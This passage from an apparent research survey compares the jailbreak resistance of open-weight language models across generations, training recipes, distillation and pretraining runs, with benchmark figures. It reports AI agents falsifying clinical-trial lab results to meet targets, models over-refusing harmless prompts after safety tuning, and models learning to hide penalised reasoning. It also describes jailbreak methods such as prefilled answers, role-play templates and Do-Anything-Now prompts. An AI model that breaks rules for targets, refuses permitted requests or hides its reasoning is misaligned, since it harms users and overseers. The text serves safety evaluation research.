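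Mitra's study is more useful because it includes both kinds of test. The plain HarmBench requests confirmed the setback in Gemma 3 without any adaptation, at least for non-refusals. Under replayed old attacks, however, Gemma 1 had slightly higher non-refusal rates than Gemma 3. Together, the results suggest that Gemma 3 was worse than Gemma 2 at refusing, and that how it compares with Gemma 1 depends on the attack.

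Fixed tests also show mixed results when nobody is trying to trick the model. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave AI agents 40 work tasks in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to reach a performance target. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial could meet its quota only by changing laboratory results. Each task had two versions, one that required the agent to reach the target and one that only encouraged it. From one generation to the next, the share of runs with deliberate violations fell in five of the nine model families and rose in the other four.

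With about 80 runs per model and violation rates near 30%, chance could easily produce a 14-percentage-point difference, so some of those nine changes may not be real. Li and colleagues recommend the benchmark for detecting setbacks between versions but say it cannot support causal claims about training. The same limit applies to the Gemma and multimodal studies, because the testers did not control how developers trained the models.

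The conclusion can also depend on how many releases are compared and how many attempts each model gets. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined the gap between how often models write working code and how often that code is also secure. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap was smaller in the newest version than in the first, but it widened in between. The widening appeared only when each model had 50 attempts at a task, which measures whether any of many answers is secure, and not when it had one, which measures whether a single answer is. The Gemma search resembles the setting with many attempts, and Ford and colleagues' test resembles the setting with one. With only two releases per family, Ford and colleagues also cannot tell a lasting trend from a temporary setback like Gemma 3's.

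## Thirty-two open models from 2024 and 2025 under one test

Comparing the safety of different developers' models requires testing them with the same prompts, attacks and judge. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, published by a team at Huawei in January 2026, did this for 32 open-weight models from thirteen families, with between 3 and 235 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the safest family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3. The most vulnerable were Mistral's 7B v0.3, ByteDance's Seed-OSS and a group of small models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning generated by its large R1 model.

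### How the test worked

The team used five public datasets.

| Dataset | Harmful prompts | Jailbreak methods |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | None |
| XSTest | 200 | None |
| HarmBench, standard set | 200 | None |
| SorryBench | 9,236 | 20 |
| StrongREJECT | 11,573 | 36 |

The team sent each prompt unchanged and then with each of four attacks. Two attacks added text to the user's message, and the other two wrote the start of the model's answer. Ten of the 32 models can answer either immediately or after reasoning at length, and the team ran these in both modes, giving 42 combinations of model and mode. With about 22,000 prompts and five conditions, that comes to about 4.6 million calls, the number the paper reports.

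The judge was Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a safety classifier from Alibaba, which also makes the Qwen models. It classified every response nine times, and the majority decided. Voting reduces random errors. In one example, the judge gave a harmless response some label other than "safe" about 20% of the time, and a majority of nine such votes would be wrong only about 2% of the time. But if the judge misclassifies some kind of response 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong 73% of the time. The team found that the judge had a slight bias toward flagging reasoning that discusses a harmful request before refusing it.

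### Scoring by the worst case

For each dataset, the team took the condition with the highest attack success rate and ignored the others. It then averaged the five results:

model score = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅) ÷ 5

where w₁ is the worst rate on the first dataset, and so on. Suppose Model A gives unsafe responses 1% of the time in four conditions and 95% of the time in the fifth, while Model B does so 40% of the time in all five. Model A scores 95% on that dataset and Model B 40%, although Model A is much safer in four conditions out of five. Seed-OSS is a real case of this. One attack raised its rate from 0.6% to 96.5%, so its place near the bottom says little about how it handles an ordinary harmful request.

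The worst case is a sensible measure for open weights, since an attacker who has downloaded a model can try everything. But it is not quite fair between models, because those with two modes faced ten conditions instead of five, and extra conditions can raise a maximum but never lower it. The team also counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful, which gives reasoning models a second way to fail.

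The equal weighting of datasets matters too. The three small sets contain about 4% of the harmful prompts but determine 60% of the score.

### Did newer models do better?

The paper dates its models from September 2023 to December 2025, but the first date is wrong because it belongs to Mistral's original 7-billion-parameter model, and the team tested version 0.3. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* describes changes from version 0.2, including a larger vocabulary, and OpenRouter's *Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3* (2024), a listing on a model-hosting service, gives a creation date of 27 May 2024. The study therefore has no models from 2023 and none that count as older in the sense used here. Its date for Mistral's newest model, Ministral 3, agrees with Mistral AI's *Changelog*.

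The correction shortens the period over which Mistral improved from 27 months to 18. The paper reports that the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 had a lower attack success rate than version 0.3 "by 40.2%". This probably means percentage points, because the paper also describes a change between 0% and 35.2% as a reduction of 35.2%. A proportional reduction would be a smaller improvement, with a starting rate of 80%, for example, falling to about 48% instead of 40%. The newer model also has twice as many parameters, so the improvement may not come from safety tuning.

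Alibaba's models give cleaner evidence because two of them have the same size and architecture. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out in April 2025, and a reasoning version followed in July. When both models reasoned before answering, the April model gave unsafe responses to 16.8% of SorryBench prompts under the stronger attack on the user's message, compared with 2.0% for the July model. Under the most effective attack, the rate fell from 35.0% to 15.2%. The drops can't be due to size, but Alibaba had also switched from training one model for both reasoning and non-reasoning modes to training a separate model for each, which may have helped.

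Zhipu's GLM models also improved, but GLM-4.5-Air (July 2025), Seed-OSS (August 2025) and Huawei's own openPangu-Embedded-7B (September 2025) all scored worse than Meta's older Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (July 2024). Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because all three have two modes and Llama has one. Under the most effective attack on SorryBench, 43.8% of Seed-OSS's responses were unsafe when it reasoned first, but only 20.1% of its final answers were. For GLM-4.5-Air, the figures were 39.0% and 20.1%. The results suggest that several developers improved on their own earlier models, but that a buyer choosing between developers would learn little from release dates.

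### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with 21 and 117 billion parameters. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful text, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the pretraining data. In post-training, it used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the written safety rules and how to reason about them before it answers.

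OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains the method as OpenAI used it on its earlier o-series models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, give the model safety-related requests, and collect its reasoning and answers. A reward model that can see the rules filters out the poor ones.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers that remain, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
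4. Use reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring new answers.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble the context distillation Meta used for Llama 2-Chat. The main difference is that Meta's model learned only the safer answer, while OpenAI's also learns the reasoning that leads to it.

OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to prioritize system instructions over developer instructions, and developer instructions over user instructions. This worked less well. When a user tried to make the model say a forbidden phrase, the larger gpt-oss model avoided saying it 78% of the time, compared with 92% for OpenAI's closed o4-mini.

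OpenAI did not directly reward or penalise gpt-oss for its written reasoning, because earlier research had found that models penalised for bad reasoning could learn to hide it. The reasoning may therefore contain text that breaks OpenAI's own rules. The Huawei team's scoring counts such text against gpt-oss, which makes the model's first place more impressive.

The study ranks the smaller gpt-oss above the larger one, but this order is not reliable. In OpenAI's tests with StrongREJECT jailbreaks, the larger model did slightly better in all four categories. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the models' safety comes from deliberative alignment and how much from the filtered data, because OpenAI did not release a version that lacked either one.

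### Does reasoning first make a model safer?

Running the same weights with and without reasoning is a better test of whether reasoning makes a model safer than comparing different models, because it keeps size, data and training fixed. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* presents the fact that its three safest models all reason before they answer as evidence that reasoning protects them, but Seed-OSS, GLM-4.5-Air and openPangu can also reason and did badly. The rates below compare the two modes on SorryBench without the added attacks.

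| Model | Answers at once | Reasons first, final answer only | Reasons first, reasoning or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |

Reasoning made the three Qwen models less safe and GLM safer. On average, it raised the rate of harmful responses by 7 percentage points when harmful reasoning counted, but by 1.5 points when only the final answer counted. The right count depends on who will see the reasoning, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it.

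Under the most effective attack, reasoning made most models safer. The larger gpt-oss never gave an unsafe response on AdvBench when it reasoned first, but gave one 35.2% of the time when the team tried to make it answer immediately. In one attacked example, the smaller gpt-oss compared the request with OpenAI's policy in its reasoning, identified it as disallowed and refused, which is the behavior deliberative alignment is meant to produce.

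The figure of 35.2% may overstate what reasoning contributes, because some of the harm may come from the unfamiliar format the team used to turn reasoning off. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason at low, medium or high effort, not to skip reasoning, so the team had to force the model into that format. Even then, it sometimes wrote out its reasoning in the answer.

### Learning to reason from another model

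In early 2025, DeepSeek made several smaller models better at reasoning by fine-tuning them on text written by its R1 model, a method called distillation. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment, because DeepSeek trained existing models further for its own reasons and anyone can test the versions from before and after.

In the Huawei study, when the attack extended the user's message, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of AdvBench prompts, and DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B model did so for 58.6%. The paper treats the two as one model before and after distillation. However, DEV.co's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B*, a third-party listing, gives the starting model as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later release. Some of the increase could therefore have come from Meta's changes between versions 3.1 and 3.3. Distillation is still the most likely cause, because a 50-point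 increase is too large to attribute to those changes without evidence, but the comparison needs to be repeated with the right starting model.

A probable reason is that the new training contained little about refusing. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1 was trained by reinforcement learning with a safety reward model built from 106,000 labelled prompts, but that DeepSeek documents no safety training for the distilled models. Without training to preserve refusals, fine-tuning on long, helpful solutions could easily weaken them.

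The other distilled models do not show such a clear loss. Under the same kind of attack, distillation made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 safer, and barely changed the safety of the other two Qwen models. The paper still concludes that distillation systematically weakens safety, mainly because the distilled models did worse under the most effective attack. But even under that attack, when the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoned before answering, 36.5% of its responses on SorryBench were unsafe before distillation and 37.3% after. I think distillation can remove a great deal of safety, but doesn't always.

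### The same base model, trained in different ways

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested 121 models with 46 tests of safety, security and privacy, scoring each from 0 to 100, where higher is better. They made two kinds of comparison relevant to training, one between models built from the same base and one between models of different sizes in the same family. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

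| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-distilled version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful prompts | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Willingness to answer harmless prompts | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| Accuracy on altered language questions | 56.9 | 2.6 |

The first two rows agree with the Huawei result on the larger Llama. The third shows that the distilled model, though less safe, was no less likely to refuse harmless questions. Deniz and colleagues do not say whether their Llama 3.1 8B is the base model or the chat model, though its high safety score suggests the chat model. If DeepSeek started from the base model, the distilled version never had Meta's safety tuning, so the gap reflects what DeepSeek's training lacked rather than any safety tuning it removed.

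The last row is the paper's headline result, "distillation-induced robustness collapse". It measures accuracy on questions whose wording was altered to cause mistakes, such as whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. The test does not involve harmful requests. Most questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score nearly 50. A score of 2.6 suggests that the model usually failed to give a usable answer. Each response had a limit of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), and a model that reasons at length could run out before reaching its answer.

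Deniz and colleagues offer a different explanation. DeepSeek's distillation minimises

L = average of −log p(y | x)

where y is text that the teacher wrote in response to x, and p is the probability the student gives to that text. The quantity is lowest when the student is certain of the teacher's exact words. The paper argues that this makes the student overconfident, so that small changes to a question can flip its answer. Some other methods avoid this by also correcting the student on text it has written itself. A comparison of the models' internal activity on 50 altered questions fits the idea that the two approaches differ. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, R1 distillation left Llama at 0.09 relative to the original model, while a method that included such correction left it at 0.83.

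That is good evidence that two ways of training the same model can have very different effects, but weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises the same quantity and does not usually ruin a model. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen3 also scored 65.6 on the altered questions.

Deniz and colleagues report that overall scores rise quickly with model size up to about 4 billion parameters and slowly after that. But the overall score includes factual accuracy and secure coding, which improve with general capability. Jailbreak resistance alone has a quite different relationship with size.

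| Family | About 1 billion | 3 to 4 billion | 8 to 12 billion | 27 to 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 54.5 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 53.5 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | 67.6 | 58.3 | 55.4 | 47.8 |

Qwen3.5 improved with size, Gemma 3 hardly changed and Llama got worse, so there is no common trend. HarmBench found much the same with earlier models. Qwen's improvement was also uneven, with resistance jumping by 36 points between the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models while the score for safe responses to harmful prompts fell by 11. A change in how Alibaba trained the models, or in how the testers ran them, would explain this better than size.

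The results also help show whether the setback Mitra found in Gemma was just an effect of size, because they include two generations with 27 billion parameters each. Jailbreak resistance fell from 67.0 in Gemma 2 to 48.0 in Gemma 3, so size alone does not explain the setback. The score for answering harmless prompts rose from 73.8 to 94.6. Google may have made Gemma 3 more willing to answer everything, including some prompts it should have refused. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 73.6 for jailbreak resistance and 85.3 for answering harmless prompts.

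The same trade-off applies to gpt-oss, which ranked first. Its larger model scored 91.9 for jailbreak resistance but 14.8 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0. The Huawei study did not measure over-refusal, so caution raised gpt-oss's rank and refusing harmless prompts did not lower it. The larger gpt-oss was also the main judge in aiXamine. A second judge gave almost the same scores overall (a correlation of 0.985), but this does not rule out bias in one model's results.

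### Old prompts and newer models

All five of the Huawei study's datasets were public by 2024, well before most of the models it tested, so developers could have trained on them, a common weakness of fixed prompts. The developers of the newest models had the most time to do so, which could make models appear to improve over time. The team also used the same added attacks on every model and did not try attacks that adapt to the target or build up over a conversation.

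The concern is more specific for gpt-oss because OpenAI was already using two of the five datasets, StrongREJECT and XSTest, to measure its progress, and it used them to present the main results of deliberative alignment. A developer can fit its methods to a test in this way without training on the prompts. In the model card, OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model gave safe responses to about 98% to 99% of jailbreaks from StrongREJECT. On a newer internal test with longer and more realistic conversations, its responses were safe 82% of the time for requests about violent crime and 69% for non-violent crime. OpenAI designed the newer test to be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the old prompts had become too familiar, but it does show that they leave little room to tell good models apart.

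Over-refusal shows a similar split. On XSTest the larger gpt-oss scored 92.2 in aiXamine, far above its 14.8 on OR-Bench.

Some evidence counts against the objection. One role-play jailbreak from the public datasets succeeded every time against Gemma 3, Ministral 3, Seed-OSS and openPangu, so their developers had not trained away every old attack. Familiarity with the prompts also cannot explain why three models from the second half of 2025 did worse than a Llama from 2024, since the later models had more time to learn them. The objection is more serious for the improvements in Qwen and Mistral and for the lead of gpt-oss. Their developers have not published the training data, so nobody outside can check it for the test prompts and retrain the models without them.

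## Models trained from known recipes: separating data, training run and safety tuning

An open-weight release usually includes the finished model but not the text it learned from, so outsiders can test the model but can't retrain it with one part of the recipe changed. A few developers also publish the pretraining text, the post-training examples, the code and the settings. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, has done this for several model families. With a full recipe, researchers can leave out the safety data, swap the pretraining text or repeat a run with different random choices, and see what changes.

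### Leaving out the safety data

Ai2's Tülu 3 is a public recipe for turning a base model into a chat model. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with and without the recipe's safety examples. The model scored 93.1 out of 100 on their safety tests with the examples and 74.7 without them, while its other skills stayed roughly the same. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat this experiment. Meta's earlier experiment with Llama 2-Chat gave a similar result, but Meta scored the answers with its own reward models and did not release its data.

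A score of 74.7 is fairly high for a model with no dedicated safety data. The remaining examples probably taught it to refuse some requests, since many public training sets contain answers written by other chat models. Lambert and colleagues also compared 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models fine-tuned on different public data mixes, and their safety scores ranged from 43.5 to 93.1. The 18-point effect is therefore specific to this mix, and the same safety examples might add much more to a mix that contained no refusals.

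### Training 150 models

While the Tülu 3 experiment changed the safety data on a fixed base model, Chang and colleagues applied the same safety training to base models with different pretraining. They used DataDecide, a collection of base models that Ai2 trained on 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a choice of source text and rules for filtering it, removing duplicates and mixing it with other text. For each recipe, DataDecide has three models with 1 billion parameters, which differ only in their pretraining seed.

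The team gave all 75 base models the same post-training, based on Tülu 3. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which included the safety examples, and then trained on preference pairs. They did this twice for each base model, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A judge model labelled the refusals, and the team calculated the model's non-refusal rate for each prompt, leaving out incoherent responses. These 3,212 rates make up the model's profile. Two models with similar profiles tend to fail on the same prompts.

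The team compared profiles by their correlation, but first had to deal with sampling noise. If a model's true non-refusal rate on a prompt is 50%, the rate in 20 responses will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would therefore not have perfectly correlated profiles. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = r ÷ √(ρₐ × ρ_b)

where r is the observed correlation between models a and b, and each ρ is a model's reliability, meaning how well its profile would match a second profile of the same model. The team estimated reliability by comparing each model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.930 and both reliabilities are 0.945, the corrected correlation is 0.984.

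### Which jailbreaks work

The 150 models form three kinds of pair, depending on how much of their pretraining they share.

| What the two models share | What differs | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | Post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | Pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.779 |

Two models built from one pretraining run fail on nearly the same jailbreaks. A new run on the same data lowers the correlation between the two models' failures by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The three correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. Which jailbreaks worked on a model therefore depended much more on its particular pretraining run than on its data.

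Even the lowest correlation is high because some prompts are easy or hard for every model. All the models tended to refuse blunt requests and to comply with those wrapped in the strongest jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts that people put around a harmful request. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, the advantage of sharing a pretraining run grew from 0.210 to 0.525 on HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks. The remaining variation is in how a model reacts to a particular combination of template and request, and it seems to depend largely on chance in pretraining.

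Publishing the seed would not remove this chance variation, because graphics processors can add numbers in different orders, and the resulting rounding differences grow during training. The team pretrained one of the models twice more with the same seed, the same data in the same order and the same starting weights. After post-training, models from these repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other and with models from the original run, only a little above the level for different seeds.

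The team also looked for the difference inside the models. Earlier research had found that a model's tendency to refuse a prompt can appear as a single direction in its internal activity, so researchers can measure it as one number per prompt. Chang and colleagues edited one model so that its number for each prompt matched that of a model from another run. Across 12 such pairs, the edit closed about 49% of the gap between the correlation for separate runs and that for a shared run. Assigning the same values to the wrong prompts made the pair less alike. Much of the difference between runs therefore seems to lie in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal, though the team tested this on only one data recipe.

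The judge could have created the pattern by making the same mistakes on similar responses. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one. In their labels, models from the same run were still more alike than models from different runs, by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The difference was 0.203 with the judge's labels for the same responses, so the judge may have exaggerated it somewhat.

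### How often jailbreaks work

A profile correlation says nothing about which model is safer overall. The table gives invented non-refusal rates for three models on four prompts.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 40% |

Models A and B have a correlation of 1, although B fails much more often. Models A and C fail equally often overall but have a correlation of −1, because C fails most on the prompts where A fails least.

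The data recipe mattered much more for the average rate than for the profile. Chang and colleagues split the variance in the average rate across the 150 models into three parts.

| Source of variance | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals overlap too much to establish that the data recipe matters more than the training run. The study does show that chance in training accounts for a good part of the variance, and quite possibly most of it.

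Every model in the grid had the same safety training, so it could not contribute to the variance, and these shares don't measure how much safety tuning matters. The shares also depend on which recipes the team compared. The data would have accounted for almost none of the variance if the 25 recipes had been nearly identical, and might have accounted for more of it if they had differed more, for instance because some developers had removed dangerous text.

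The judge often mistook refusals for compliance on jailbreak prompts, and its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%. Correcting for its errors with a sample of human labels lowered the rate to 27.8%, with an interval of 23.0% to 32.4%. The corrected averages for the 25 recipes ranged from 24.6% to 34.7%, so the best and worst recipes were only about 10 percentage points apart. The shares in the table use corrected rates, but the uncorrected ones give almost the same split.

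### What one checkpoint per generation can show

Nearly every comparison of older and later models tests one finished copy, or checkpoint, of each. With one model per recipe, Chang and colleagues found that 23.4% of comparisons between two recipes put them in the opposite order from the average of all six models per recipe. A single model's average rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate for its recipe. If the errors of two models are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

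√(3.44² + 3.44²) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

so a gap between two recipes would have to be nearly 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With three base models per recipe, about 5.5 points would be enough. These figures use the judge's uncorrected labels.

If larger models vary by a similar amount, the 2-point difference in harmful responses that Mitra found between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 is far too small to support any conclusion about Google's methods. The 46-point gap between Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna on HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks is much more reliable, both because it is large and because the two models were built on the same base model, so they share any chance effects of pretraining.

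All this applies to using tests to judge a training method. Someone who only wants to know whether to use a particular model can test that model, whether or not it benefited from chance in its training run.

Rankings of attacks are even less stable. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on a second model in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the lead reversed on a model from another run about a quarter of the time. If a tester finds that role-play is the main weakness of an older model but not of its successor, the difference may just reflect variation between training runs.

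Chance also affects studies that replay old attacks on new models. Of the prompts that got past one model at least 90% of the time, 75.0% also got past a model from the same training run at that rate, and 60.9% did so with a model from another run of the same recipe. A developer that pretrained a model again would therefore see some old jailbreaks stop working without having fixed anything. The effect on an average over many prompts is modest, as the most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run.

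### Would larger models behave the same way?

Nobody has repeated the study with large models, mainly because of the computing time required. Pretraining one of the 1-billion-parameter models took about 745 processor-hours on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with about 30 for post-training. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 processor-hours on the older A100 chip. A grid of 75 such runs would take more than a million.

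On the main data recipe, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for 1 billion. The effect didn't disappear as models grew, but this range is too narrow to predict the effect at 70 billion.

Large commercial models also get a different kind of safety training. Meta red-teamed Llama 2-Chat over several rounds and trained it on the results, which could remove some of the weaknesses specific to one training run. Chang and colleagues trained every base model on the same fixed set of examples, which was not adapted to each model's failures. Chance in pretraining probably still affects large models, but there is no good reason to expect the same percentages.

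### Changing the safety data as well

The finding that the pretraining run matters most for which jailbreaks work holds when the safety training stays the same. The team also post-trained three of the base models again, replacing Tülu 3's safety data with other public safety data. Among models trained on the same safety data, those from the same run still resembled each other more than those from different runs. However, changing only the safety data altered which jailbreaks worked more than changing only the run did. Successive generations from one developer usually differ in both, so a change in their weaknesses could come from either.

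Nearly all of the extra change was on test prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks with separate training and test sets. Tülu 3's safety data include the training set, while the replacement data came from other collections. Training on Tülu 3's data therefore exposed the models to jailbreaks made in much the same way as the test prompts, even if no prompt was in both sets.

### Test prompts in the training data

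Tülu 3's safety data and several test sets share some prompts because they draw on the same jailbreaks from real conversations with chatbots. Lambert and colleagues designed a check for such overlap based on runs of eight tokens (8-grams) and used it to remove training examples that resembled test prompts. Chang and colleagues removed the overlapping test prompts instead because they wanted to keep the published training data unchanged.

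The check compares a test prompt with each user message in the training data and marks every token that belongs to an 8-gram found in both. The prompt counts as overlapping if more than half of its tokens are marked. For example, if a 20-token prompt shares 12 consecutive tokens with a training message, 60% of its tokens are marked and the team drops it. If the longest shared run is seven tokens, the check marks nothing, even if the two texts mean the same thing.

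A jailbreak template is often far longer than the request inside it, so a prompt can overlap heavily with the training data even when the request is new. Chang and colleagues therefore dropped a whole template if any prompt that used it failed the overlap check, which removed 18 of HarmBench's 114 templates. They started with 6,532 prompts, including plain and harmless ones. The overlap check removed 194 of these and the template rule another 46, and all but 16 of the removed prompts were human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench. On some short prompts, the check mistakenly matched a harmful request to a harmless one.

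Overlap can be much greater when nobody removes it. Testers use a collection of Do-Anything-Now prompts, a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks, as a benchmark. Lambert and colleagues found 54.0% of these prompts in WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, and 90.3% in the million conversations that Zheng and colleagues released.

Later models could benefit most from this. Zheng and colleagues published their collection of conversations after the release of Alpaca, the first Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat, so those models could not have trained on the published version. Any developer working in 2024 or later could have used it, perhaps just as a source of realistic conversations, without intending to train on a safety test. A later model may then refuse the familiar jailbreaks but handle new ones no better than an older model does.

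Training a model to refuse known jailbreaks is worthwhile because people still use them. But a score on familiar prompts doesn't measure how well the model refuses unfamiliar ones. The 8-gram check doesn't fully resolve this, because it misses paraphrases and prompts like WildJailbreak's, which resemble the training examples without copying them.

### The same safety training on different models

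If different models get similar safety training, any remaining differences must come from something else. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) gave similar safety training to Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). They used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that needs no reward model, and tested the models on topics and jailbreak styles that were not in the training.

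Before this extra training, the larger models were safer on the two hardest tests, but after training on 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Training on all the available examples lowered attack success rates by 10 to 30 percentage points across the models and cost roughly 3 dollars for a small model and 20 for a large one.

The four models were trained on similar but not identical data. All drew on the same pool of harmful prompts, and the preferred answers came from two unrelated models. Each rejected answer was an unsafe one that the model being trained had given, so each model trained only on prompts it had already answered unsafely. The number of available pairs ranged from 2,153 to 6,410.

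The training settings also differed, with the small models updating their weights after every 8 examples and the large ones after every 64, in larger steps. Comparing an 8-billion-parameter model with a 72-billion-parameter one therefore mixes the effects of family, size and settings. Llama and Qwen models of about the same size had the same settings, so comparing them is fairer. Llama became safer with less training in that comparison too.

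Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that choices in pretraining explain this difference, but their experiment can't separate pretraining from the developers' own post-training. Meta or Alibaba had already tuned all four chat models for safety, so the Llama models may have needed only a little more training to use refusals that Meta had taught them. The researchers found nothing in the developers' technical reports that would explain the difference. Both model families were trained on more than 15 trillion tokens and had already been through preference training.

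Llama responded readily to the safety examples, but it also became overcautious. After nearly 4,000 examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. In a further experiment with 50,000 examples from a wider mix of sources, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35% of OR-Bench's main set and 70% of its hard set. The large Qwen was harder to make safe with this method, but its refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples.

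In a smaller study that used the same training data for both families, the starting model made a difference with one attack but not with another. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes models trained on the Tülu data and then attacked with optimised strings of characters. This attack succeeded 47.7% of the time on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and 38.0% on a Llama model with 1 billion. A different attack succeeded at almost equal rates, 43.0% on the Qwen model and 42.7% on the Llama model.

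*Follow the Gradient* mainly aimed to trace unsafe behaviour to particular training examples and remove them. This lowered the success rate of the optimised strings on Qwen from 47.7% to 37.0%. As a control, removing examples at random raised it to 52.0%, so the improvement did not come just from training on less data. Researchers need access to the training examples to do this kind of experiment.

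### Base models already differ

Part of the difference between chat models may exist before post-training. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 base models and their tuned versions on about 15,000 harmful prompts in each of five languages. The score is the percentage of responses that a judge model classified as safe.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
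| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 60.9% | 87.5% | +26.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.8% | 97.6% | +21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 98.7% | +29.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.6% | 99.0% | +30.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 99.1% | +27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.0% | 98.4% | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.5% | 98.3% | +19.8 |

The base models ranged from 60.5% to 88.0%. A safer base model did not always become a safer chat model. Qwen2.5 7B was the safest base model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but after tuning it was less safe than Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It gave fewer unsafe responses than Gemma before tuning (24% against 31%) but more than twice as many after it (2.4% against 1.0%).

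A small change between a base model and its tuned version is not evidence of weak safety tuning. Qwen2.5 32B gained only 10 percentage points, but it started at 88.0% and could not have gained more than 12. Most of the tuned models scored so close to 100% that the test could barely separate them, and harder jailbreaks might have revealed larger differences.

Friedrich and colleagues found that larger base models tended to be safer. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' earlier finding that plain harmful requests worked more often on more capable base models. The two studies used different prompts and judges, and a base model can look safe just by writing something irrelevant. The trend with size is also uneven. Gemma 2 gained only 3 points between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the largest Qwen2.5 scored nearly 10 points below the 32-billion-parameter version.

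Both this study and the retrofitting experiment judged responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta built from a Llama model. This choice could have affected both sets of results, and Friedrich and colleagues warn that it could distort those for Llama models in particular. In the retrofitting study, five people checked responses to 1,000 requests and agreed with the classifier about 78% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. That is reasonable for a judge, but an error rate of this size could easily hide or create a difference of one or two points between models that score 98% or 99%. Friedrich and colleagues also note that the English prompts behind their test had been public for more than six months, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

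## Open models against closed systems in 2025 and 2026

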